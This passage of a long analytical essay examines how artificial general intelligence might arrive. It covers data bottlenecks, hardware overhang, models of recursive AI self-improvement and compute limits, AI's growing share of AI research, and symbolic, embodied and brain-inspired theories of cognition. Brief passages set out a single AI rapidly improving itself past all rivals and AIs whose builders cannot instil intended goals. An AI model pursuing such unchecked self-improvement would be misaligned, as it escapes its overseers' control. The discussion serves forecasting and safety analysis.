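Synthetic data might reduce the need for human text. *Baby Scale* (2026) found that models trained on recordings of children's surroundings improved acceptably at grammar as the amount of text grew, but improved more slowly on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. Models can evidently learn more per word from synthetic text. But such text normally comes from a larger model trained on trillions of words, so much of the data requirement has only moved to the larger model.

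In mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answers, a model can produce its own training examples without a better teacher. No program can check whether a manager handled a dispute well, so developers would still have to ask people for their opinions or wait a long time for results.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that data shortages will slow the early stages of rapid AI-driven progress but not stop it. One of its arguments is that software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data. This argument is weaker if Millidge is right, because much of the measured software progress would then have come from better data, and extending the trend assumes that data will keep improving.

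Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel's team cites, argues more convincingly that much of the past improvement came from trying different selections of text to see which produced the best model, and that automated researchers could do much of this work. They would eventually run out of useful ways to filter the same web pages, though, and would have to create or collect new data.

### What data would decide about an AGI

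If data is the main constraint, an AI system will be good at whatever its developers have found, bought or built examples of, and its abilities will be uneven by human standards. Smaller models, which are cheaper to run, may be more uneven still. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) found that small and large models differ little on facts that appear often in their training text, but that large models learn rare facts better. A small model might therefore match a large one on the capital of France but be much less reliable on the by-laws of a small town.

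Models would also gain skills one profession at a time. Millidge took the need for so many experts and practice environments as a sign that models lack the core of human learning, and became slightly more doubtful that AGI was near. A reader replied that this might not matter much, because companies can find a valuable skill that their models lack, build the training material and include it in the next run. The reader thought companies could automate most jobs this way within a decade or so, and added that models already improve at some tasks without specific training and that AI is starting to automate the process of adding skills. Nobody in the exchange gave figures for what it would cost to treat every major occupation as developers have treated programming, so it is hard to say how gradual the change would be.

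Slow learning costs the owner less than the million-fold gap implies, because all copies of a model share the same training. If a model is trained on 10<sup>13</sup> words and then runs as ten million copies, that is a million words per copy, about what a child in a talkative home hears in a month. The saving is much smaller for knowledge that only a few workers need, such as how one hospital runs its wards. The model can read the hospital's documents, but a new nurse may learn more from the first few cases.

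A system that learned from human writing would sound human and share many human beliefs and mistakes, even if it learned very differently from people. Such systems might also differ less from one another than people do. Frank found far more variation in acceleration among children than among his models, even when he changed the models' training data. Competing companies that train on the same web pages and buy from the same suppliers could sell AI workers with similar blind spots.

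Ownership of AGI would depend partly on who holds the scarce data. A hospital group with millions of private records, or a company that has paid thousands of specialists for worked examples, would have data that a rival couldn't get by buying chips. The advantage might not last after the model is released, because rivals could gain much of it by distillation.

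## How the last missing ingredient affects how suddenly AGI arrives

An AGI built from scratch needs chips, a learning algorithm and data, while a brain emulation needs chips and an accurate copy of a brain. The ingredients for either are unlikely to all be ready in the same year. The last one to arrive determines the date of AGI and affects how many copies can run in the first week and how much warning people get.

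### Cheap chips waiting for a program

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with an argument by Moravec and others that human-level AI should exist before 2060. They expected computers more powerful than a brain to become cheap within a few decades, and somebody to write the software within about twenty years after that.

In the summary of their conference talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg accepts the forecast about hardware but doubts that software follows so reliably. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software had often brought larger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable rise in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected that AI depends on rare insights that researchers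 have to reach one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the previous one.

Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much hardware would exist when the first human-level AI worked. If researchers know how to build one but can't yet afford to run it, the first project will succeed on the biggest machine it can get and have little computing power left for a second copy. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as the hardware. But if the algorithm comes last, chips will have kept getting cheaper long after they were good enough to run it. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, lets the owner run many copies, or faster and larger ones, almost immediately. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, and pessimists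 a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a change that was both late and smooth.

The size of an overhang is easy to calculate if the program's needs stay fixed. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips is that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, so a delay of *t* years multiplies the copies that a given budget can run by

1.49<sup>*t*</sup>.

Over ten years, this factor is about 54. A million H100-equivalents might run only 10,000 copies of a very demanding AGI. At New Carlisle's prices, those chips cost about $50 billion. If the algorithm arrives ten years later, the same $50 billion buys enough chips to run 540,000 copies.

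Over shorter delays, spending matters more than prices. Cheaper chips alone multiply the number of copies by only 2.2 in two years. Companies also buy more chips every year, and the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size has been growing about 3.4-fold a year, or almost twelvefold in two years. Most of those chips would be running older AI systems, but their owners could switch them to an AGI far faster than anyone could build a new data centre.

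The argument for a gradual arrival has weakened since 2010, because it assumed that running the first AGI would take nearly all the computing power its makers could afford. Training today's systems takes far more computing power than running a copy. Forethought estimates that a company with enough chips to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. So even if chips are the last ingredient, the developer will have many of them free to run copies of the AGI as soon as training ends.

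AGI could still arrive gradually if the first systems think slowly. Forethought acknowledges that the first AGI might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, and that number would rise as engineers made the system more efficient.

Emulations fit the 2010 argument better because they need no training run. Sandberg suggested speeding up brain scanning and neuroscience so that the first emulation would arrive while hardware was still scarce. Only a few copies could run at first, giving people time to adjust. He cautioned that the plan works only if the neuroscience is finished before the hardware is cheap; otherwise, emulations will have an overhang of their own. The 20,000 chips that one emulation might need cost about $1 billion today, and after ten years at Epoch AI's rate they would cost less than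 $20 million. Since the main obstacle to emulation is now biological data, a sudden arrival looks more likely than the gradual one Sandberg hoped for.

He also worried that people would be unprepared for a late breakthrough. After decades of disappointment with the field, they would have little reason to maintain safeguards against sudden success, so they would probably have none when it came.

### One insight or many contributors

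A hardware overhang could benefit one project or hundreds. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008, in an exchange later published as a book (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself until it was far more capable than everything around it, in weeks or hours instead of years or decades, a jump they called "foom". Hanson also expected very fast growth, but he thought AI systems, their owners and the economy around them would improve together.

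Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly about whether AI systems could share what they learned. If they can, a project that falls behind can buy or copy what it lacks, and nobody gets very far ahead. Yudkowsky thought sharing would be hard even between two AIs of the same design. If each saw an apple for the first time and formed its own concept of it, their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on one, which makes it easier to share parts and methods.

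They also disagreed about hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson thought that superintelligent machines would get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power.

In 2023 a reader reread the roughly 700 pages and graded the predictions that later events had tested. The winner on each topic was the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and on AI arriving before brain emulation, though the second counted for little because both men had given very wide ranges of dates. Hanson won on the sharing of learned content, the sharing of algorithms and the importance of computing power. By 2023 most developers were using Transformers, and a better Transformer helped with speech, images and text. Overall, the reader judged that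 Hanson had probably done a little better, and that other ways of weighting the topics gave anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

Other readers disputed several of the grades. Some said that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Engineers can merge two networks by averaging their parameters, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained network. Defenders of Hanson's grade pointed to hobbyists training small models on GPT-4's answers. The hobbyists' method matters more for how suddenly one project could pull ahead, because a company that can't transplant part of a rival's network can still copy much of what the network does.

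One reader suggested that if researchers in 2008 had been sent H100 chips, they might eventually have invented the Transformer, but if they had been sent the Transformer papers instead, they would have got a long way quickly with the computers they had. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues count against the claim about the papers. The Transformer's advantage was modest with little computing power, so the papers would have been much less useful in 2008 than they are now.

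Another reader defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that a trained language model can run on a laptop. On this view, finding the right program takes a lot of computing power, but thinking with it takes little. The reply was that the models that fitted on a laptop were much worse than the best ones and could not keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about a human-level mind.

Hanson predicted AI's development up to 2023 better than Yudkowsky did, but people did nearly all the research in that period. Yudkowsky expected the sudden leap to begin when AI took over the research, so the grading doesn't test that prediction.

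### An undiscovered algorithm that needs few chips

In 2025, Byrnes revived the idea of a sudden leap in "Foom and Doom". He gives improvements to the core learning method a small role in past algorithmic progress, but expects AGI to come from a brain-inspired learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He thinks this algorithm would need little computing power, in which case the chips to run it already exist in enormous numbers. If each copy needed 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, it would take about ten H100s at realistic rates of use, and Colossus 2 alone could run 150,000 copies.

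His evidence for a fast change is the history of language models. In 2018 few people outside the field paid attention to them, and five years later OpenAI released GPT-4. A different approach might rise just as quickly, so the lack of an obvious candidate today is weak evidence that none will exist in 2031.

The same history gives reasons to expect some warning. OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 over four years, each better than the last and needing far more computing power, and people who were paying attention could see the trend. A defender of Byrnes could answer that these stages existed only because language models need so much computing power, and that an efficient algorithm could skip them. That is possible, but it makes language models a poor precedent for such a leap. They are evidence that a neglected idea can come to dominate a field in five years, which is much slower than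 weeks or hours.

Evidence from people supports Byrnes's view more strongly. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so a far more efficient learner is physically possible. But this doesn't show that the first artificial version would be nearly as efficient. Early versions of most inventions work poorly, and improving this one would give rivals time to notice it.

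Even a very sudden arrival doesn't have to leave one project in charge. If a small team can find an algorithm and run it on a few racks of chips, a former employee can describe it to another company with similar hardware. The team's lead would depend on how long it could keep the secret and how much it could do in the meantime.

### When AI improves its own software

Copies of an AGI could also find ways to run on fewer chips, which would free chips for more copies. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which AGIs write research papers. The model starts with one AGI that writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AGIs.

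What happens next depends on how much harder research becomes. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two AGIs need three months for the second, and four AGIs need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows down. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. The second then takes a month and a half and the third little more than a month. If the intervals kept shrinking at this rate, they would add up to eight months, by which time efficiency would be infinite. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, but nobody knows how soon.

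Outside the toy model, Forethought uses *r*, the number of times that software doubles in capability or efficiency for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. Each doubling of the software then takes

2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the previous one. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 progress accelerates, and below 1 it slows.

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. At *r* = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, which would seem very sudden to anyone outside the company, so the loop doesn't have to be self-sustaining to cause an abrupt change. At *r* = 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole series would fit into three months.

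Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in efficiency with growth in the number of people working on it. Forethought relies on estimates by Epoch AI, whose central value for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central values are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought concludes that *r* is probably above 1 for AI software. But the evidence for language models was only preliminary, and the image recognition figures measure the efficiency of training a system, whereas the toy model concerns the efficiency of running one.

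The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one scarce input can limit overall progress, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. The objection about ideas doesn't refute Forethought's argument, because *r* already measures how quickly research gets harder. The objection about performance is stronger. A hundredfold increase in computing power halves the avoidable part of a language model's loss, so software could improve faster and faster by Forethought's measure while the usefulness of its answers rose much more gradually.

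### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. The number of experiments has grown along with the number of researchers, so estimates of *r* that count only people overstate people's contribution by including work that the extra chips made possible.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, shows how much this could matter. Their figures for AI companies, as logarithmic growth rates per year, are 1.1 for software, 0.85 for researchers and 1.3 for research computing. Counting researchers alone gives a return of 1.1/0.85, or 1.3, which is enough for acceleration. If computing accounts for about two-thirds of research input, the return on all inputs together is

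1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96.

During a software-only acceleration, the supply of chips stays fixed, so doubling the number of researchers raises total research input only by a factor of 2<sup>1/3</sup>, or 1.26. The effective return falls to about 0.3. On these numbers, the acceleration would soon fade.

The result depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula that has constant elasticity of substitution, which Tom Davidson applies to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

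*Y* = [*αK*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*)*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>.

- *Y* is the speed of software progress compared with today.
- *K* is the computing power available for research and *L* is the amount of thinking, both set to 1 today.
- *α* is the weight given to computing, which Davidson sets at 0.5.
- *ρ* measures how well one input can replace the other.

If *ρ* is below zero, fixed computing power limits the speed of progress, no matter how many researchers the company adds or how clever they are. With *α* at 0.5, the limit is 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup>. The table compares this limit with the speed the formula gives for a thousand times as much thinking.

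| *ρ* | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | None |

Epoch AI had argued for a value near −0.4, which comes from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software improve only six times as fast as it does now.

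Davidson finds this implausibly slow. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and improve every piece of code. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He also notes that the manufacturing studies measured modest changes in the number of workers, whereas an AGI could increase the amount of thinking many thousandfold and make the thinkers cleverer. More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips.

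Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that the number of these would not increase. Davidson answers that this number has been falling for ten years, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, and yet algorithms have kept improving. This is his best argument, and it weakens the case for a hard limit, though algorithms might have improved faster if companies had been able to run more large experiments.

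The formula also gives odd results when the inputs are swapped. At −0.4, a company with today's staff and unlimited chips would also progress only six times as fast. The same calculation would imply that modern chips would hardly help a laboratory whose only computer was a man with an abacus. So the formula may be a fair guide for small changes in the mix of thinkers and chips, but much less reliable for the enormous changes that an AGI would bring.

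Davidson guesses that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0, and that limited computing power would slow the loop only in its later stages. The table suggests that he slightly understates this constraint. With a thousand times as much thinking, progress is 32 times as fast if *ρ* is 0 but only 10 times as fast if it is −0.2. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training computation could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

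Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They checked how a company's computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. A value of *σ* above 1 means that the company can easily replace one input with the other, and a value below 1 means that it needs both.

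Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which would leave a software-only explosion possible. When they measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

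The data can't show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. A better test would randomly give some research teams more chips and others more people, but only the AI companies could run it, and it would be expensive.

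### What the companies' own figures suggest

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for a condition for self-accelerating progress that outsiders could check. They ask whether a gain in algorithmic efficiency would cause an equally large further gain, with no growth in staff or chips. This depends on the product of three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

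1. The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have been roughly threefold a year, so the return is about 1.
2. The gain in research effort is the proportional increase in useful research when AI improves by one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index.
3. The gain in capability is the number of points by which better algorithms raise the index. They put it at 6.5 points for a 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency, or about 4.5 points for a doubling.

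Nobody has measured the second quantity well. For the product to exceed 1, this quantity must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% more research for each point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

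ln(4) / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% a point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about eleven times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high as well, because it is the engineers' own opinion and covers only part of research.

The calculation is very sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, which makes it less reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, but they also list Ho's estimate for Epoch AI, which is tenfold. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% is enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the Cunningham group call the calibration a loose first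 draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of how much AI research AI already does. *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code in 2021, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of it.

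If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the remaining 74% went no faster, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The rise in Claude's share over six months is more striking than its current level, but the share may not keep rising at the same pace if the easiest tasks came first.

Tadepalli explains why the remaining tasks matter so much by modelling research as many tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. Making AI cheaper puts more AI labour into the tasks it can already handle, which soon stops helping if people can't do the rest fast enough. Making AI more capable reduces the share of tasks that need people. The toy model with a growing number of AGIs leaves out this bottleneck because it assumes every copy can do every task from the start.

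AI may also be much better at some kinds of improvement than at others. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found savings cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but kept finding improvements. Some improvements also have a limit. If code runs at half a chip's top speed, an agent that doubles its efficiency has nothing left to gain there. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then slows until AI learns to help with the next bottleneck.

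If software progress stalls for lack of chips, more capable AI can still bring in more revenue, which its owners can spend on chips and data to restart it. This loop is slower than improving software alone because a large data centre takes about two years to build, and local opposition can also block construction. It stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

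The loop may also run through many companies at once, as Hanson expected. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models research groups that share their improvements, and finds that the field can sustain an acceleration even when no single group could alone. An outsider measuring only one company's progress might therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

People outside the industry might not notice an acceleration at first. Programs can check a faster algorithm or a mathematical proof within minutes, so AI could improve very quickly at writing both while remaining mediocre at work whose results take months to judge. Mathematicians might then have to rethink their profession in the same year that a hospital manager sees only slightly better software. Cunningham and colleagues consider this uneven acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one.

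## Symbolic, embodied and brain-inspired accounts of machine cognition

Forecasts based on chips, algorithms or data mostly leave open what thinking is. Some researchers believe it consists of manipulating symbols, others believe it arises from moving a body through the world, and others believe it depends on something specific to brains. Each theory implies a different kind of AGI. If an AGI had to learn through a body, for example, it could spread no faster than factories could build robots.

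### Thinking as the manipulation of symbols

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI, proposed a general law of intelligence, the hypothesis that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions, and can create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which lets the machine use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process, which the machine can then carry out.

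"Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent. Ordinary computers very nearly meet the definition of such a system, so an AGI running on ordinary chips would support this half of the hypothesis even if nobody had written rules for it. "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system, including a brain, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. This half is riskier because Newell and Simon meant it as a claim about how the intelligent system itself is organised.

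The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends a hybrid, in which a neural network recognises patterns and a symbolic program applies rules to them. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes a hybrid by Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, that used a network to identify objects in a picture and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether one object was behind another. By her account, a network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with 7,000. Hybrids may also use less energy. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rivals, though he concedes that its designers built it for one purpose. In both cases, people had worked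 out part of the problem's structure in advance, which an AGI would have to do for itself.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus claims that the industry now accepts his view. His main evidence is the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At its centre is a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. This component belongs to the harness, the software around the model, so it shows that engineers don't trust the model to do everything, but not that the model's own reasoning is symbolic. Marcus also claims that the product is better because of these rules and not because of scaling, but he doesn't compare it with a weaker model in the same harness.

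Mathematics provides a better test because symbolic software can check proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combined a language model with classical search. A year later, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, in the company's own test under competition conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* stresses that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without code or mathematical software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer reasoning time, the same explanation a defender of computing power would give.

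OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes a model that found its arguments before translating them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The tokens used to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000. In October 2026 the company released 722 more manuscripts, nearly all from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

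A language model can find a difficult proof without symbolic help, but people need a symbolic checker such as Lean to know which proofs to believe. In *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says that companies see this combination of machine learning's insight and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. An employer could let a cheap, unreliable model make many attempts and keep only those that pass the check. This works for proofs and much of programming, but no similar checker exists for decisions such as whether to close a hospital ward.

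Sutton told Nature, in the article that Scientific American republished, that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". He need not object to proof checkers, though, because they leave the system free to find its own methods. In training, they can also score millions of attempts, which turns computing power into ability. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) recommends hybrids where people need structured knowledge and trustworthy results, and the evidence supports this. The evidence gives much less support to the view that builders must put symbols inside the part of the system that thinks.

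### Thinking with a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against the symbolic approach on the grounds that human skill is mostly not a store of facts and rules. A program that relies on stored facts has to pick out the relevant ones, and if it does so by rules, it needs further rules to decide when those apply. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out, as a glass of water does to someone thirsty. Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks could do without explicit rules, but he thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs.

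The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a similar view in the 1980s and built insect-like robots that connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. The robots relied on fresh sensor readings instead of a central description of their surroundings.

Experiments on animals give the embodied view some support. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day on a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other, which sat in a basket, through the same scene. Only the walking kittens learned to guide their paws properly by sight. Acting evidently matters for some kinds of learning, but the experiment does not show that it matters for abstract tasks such as planning a budget.

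Language models have no bodies, but they write programs and prove theorems. If we judge by results, Dreyfus's view is wrong about a large share of office work. His followers can reply that the models learned what is relevant from text written by people who do have bodies. That may well be true, but it would not affect the models' usefulness to an employer.

Robots have made slower progress. Figure, an American company, said in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over eleven months, which is useful work but a single repeated job. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot and planned for employees to steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. Language models do better at programming robots, though that is a very different skill from folding laundry with one. A notice on the page of Anthropic's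 *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7, without human help, completed a set of robotics tasks about 20 times faster than the fastest human team had.

Moravec explained this gap in the 1980s in terms of computing power. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect sight and movement but very little time to work on abstract reasoning. Sight and movement occupy much of the brain, which is why movement feels easy to people. Moravec therefore expected housework to need more computing power than chess, but to need nothing else. Practice with simulated bodies may also replace some physical practice, though software still imitates friction and soft materials poorly.

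Even if Moravec is right, physical work would make an AGI more expensive and slower to deploy. A $20,000 robot in constant use for five years costs about 46 cents an hour, four times the 11 cents for the chips that run one copy of a small model. Building robots for ten million copies would cost $200 billion and take years, whereas the copies themselves could start running within days.

### World models and learning from experience

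Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, shares some of this criticism of language models. He thinks intelligence depends on a world model, an internal model that predicts the effects of the system's possible actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company based on this idea.

One of his arguments compares text with vision. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

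16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

A training text of 30 trillion tokens, at three bytes each, contains about as many bytes as a child takes in through vision. LeCun concludes that a system limited to text misses most of what a child learns from. But one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so the child may receive far less new information than the raw byte count.

Another of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a chance *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* tokens all go well is

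(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *e* is 0.1% and *n* is 10,000, the chance of making no errors is about 1 in 22,000. But a model can go back and correct most of its mistakes. OpenAI's Olympiad model worked for hours and still produced valid proofs. The argument looked stronger before models could do this.

LeCun's alternative is to train networks on video to predict an abstract summary of the next scene. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In 2025 his group at Meta trained one such network, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down, for robot arms in laboratories it had no data from. The result is promising, but V-JEPA 2 is still very far from being a general worker.

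Language models may also contain world models of a kind. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) cites a network trained only on written chess moves, in which researchers found an encoding of the board and an estimate of the opponent's skill. Chess is an easy case because the moves determine the position completely, whereas no text describes a physical setting such as a kitchen that fully.

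Someone who thinks computing power matters most can accept nearly all of LeCun's argument, because video is another source of data and his method uses chips more efficiently to learn from it. The disagreement is about whether developers can reach artificial general intelligence by extending language models or have to start again.

David Silver and Richard Sutton emphasize action in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn over months or years from the results of their actions. The rewards would be outcomes in the world, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than a person's opinion of an answer. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to tell which attempts worked. Marcus counts the same system as a victory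 for symbols, and it also used a great deal of computing power, so its success doesn't show which account is right.

This kind of learning would change how an AGI acquires skills and how suddenly it affects the economy. Silver and Sutton note that real experiments take time, which would slow progress in fields such as medicine. They also expect such agents to reason in ways that people don't, so an agent's motives and mistakes might become less human as it learned more from experience.

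Lifelong learning could also make copies more expensive, because they would no longer share one set of parameters. The rack in Epoch AI's example, which runs Kimi K2.6 most efficiently with about 870 copies, has around 13 terabytes of memory. If each copy had learned separately and needed its own 500 gigabytes of parameters, the rack would hold only 26 copies. Developers could avoid most of this extra memory use by storing only a small set of changes for each copy, if small changes are enough to learn a job.

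### Borrowing from the brain

Brain-inspired AI treats the mind as a set of methods that engineers could take from the brain without copying a particular person's mind. In 2017, Daniel Eth compared this approach with from-scratch AI and emulation in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*. Brain-inspired AI requires a conceptual understanding of how the brain works, but engineers can fill gaps with their own algorithms. Emulation requires much more detail, and Eth thinks collecting it will probably take probes small enough to record what happens inside living synapses.

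Eth agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-inspired AI is more dangerous than either from-scratch AI or brain emulation. It would be messier than from-scratch AI, so its builders would find it harder to give it the goals they wanted. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit. Eth says that expected safety plotted against likeness to the brain forms a J-shaped curve, which dips at brain-inspired AI and rises to its highest point at emulation.

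Bostrom and Eth disagree about whether from-scratch AI or brain emulation should come first. Bostrom leans towards from-scratch AI. He argues that it would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so people will have to face its risks at some point, and starting with emulation would only add another dangerous transition. Eth replies that emulated people could make the later transition safer. Developers could choose careful and ethical people to emulate, run the emulations faster than humans and have them work on AI safety. He admits that this selection might fail in an economy like the one Hanson describes, where employers copy whoever is most profitable.

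Language models have weakened the case for the first part of Eth's curve. He assumed that programmers would devise a from-scratch AI's algorithms and have to specify values such as fairness explicitly, which he called a Herculean task. Today's models are from-scratch AI by his definition, but they are very messy, and developers cannot simply read a model's goals in its code. But the models have learned a great deal about fairness from human writing, so the harder task now is to make them act on it. It is no longer clear that brain-inspired AI would be less safe than from-scratch AI.

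Bostrom's warning still applies to the kind of efficient, brain-like learner Byrnes expects, if its builders copy how people learn but not what makes them care about one another. Eth's case for emulation has weakened more, because an emulation is unlikely to arrive first and would have human values only if the copy were very accurate.

Defenders of computing power have a more basic objection to brain-inspired design. They argue that if the brain's methods are useful, large-scale training may produce them without anyone studying the brain.

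### A workspace inside a language model

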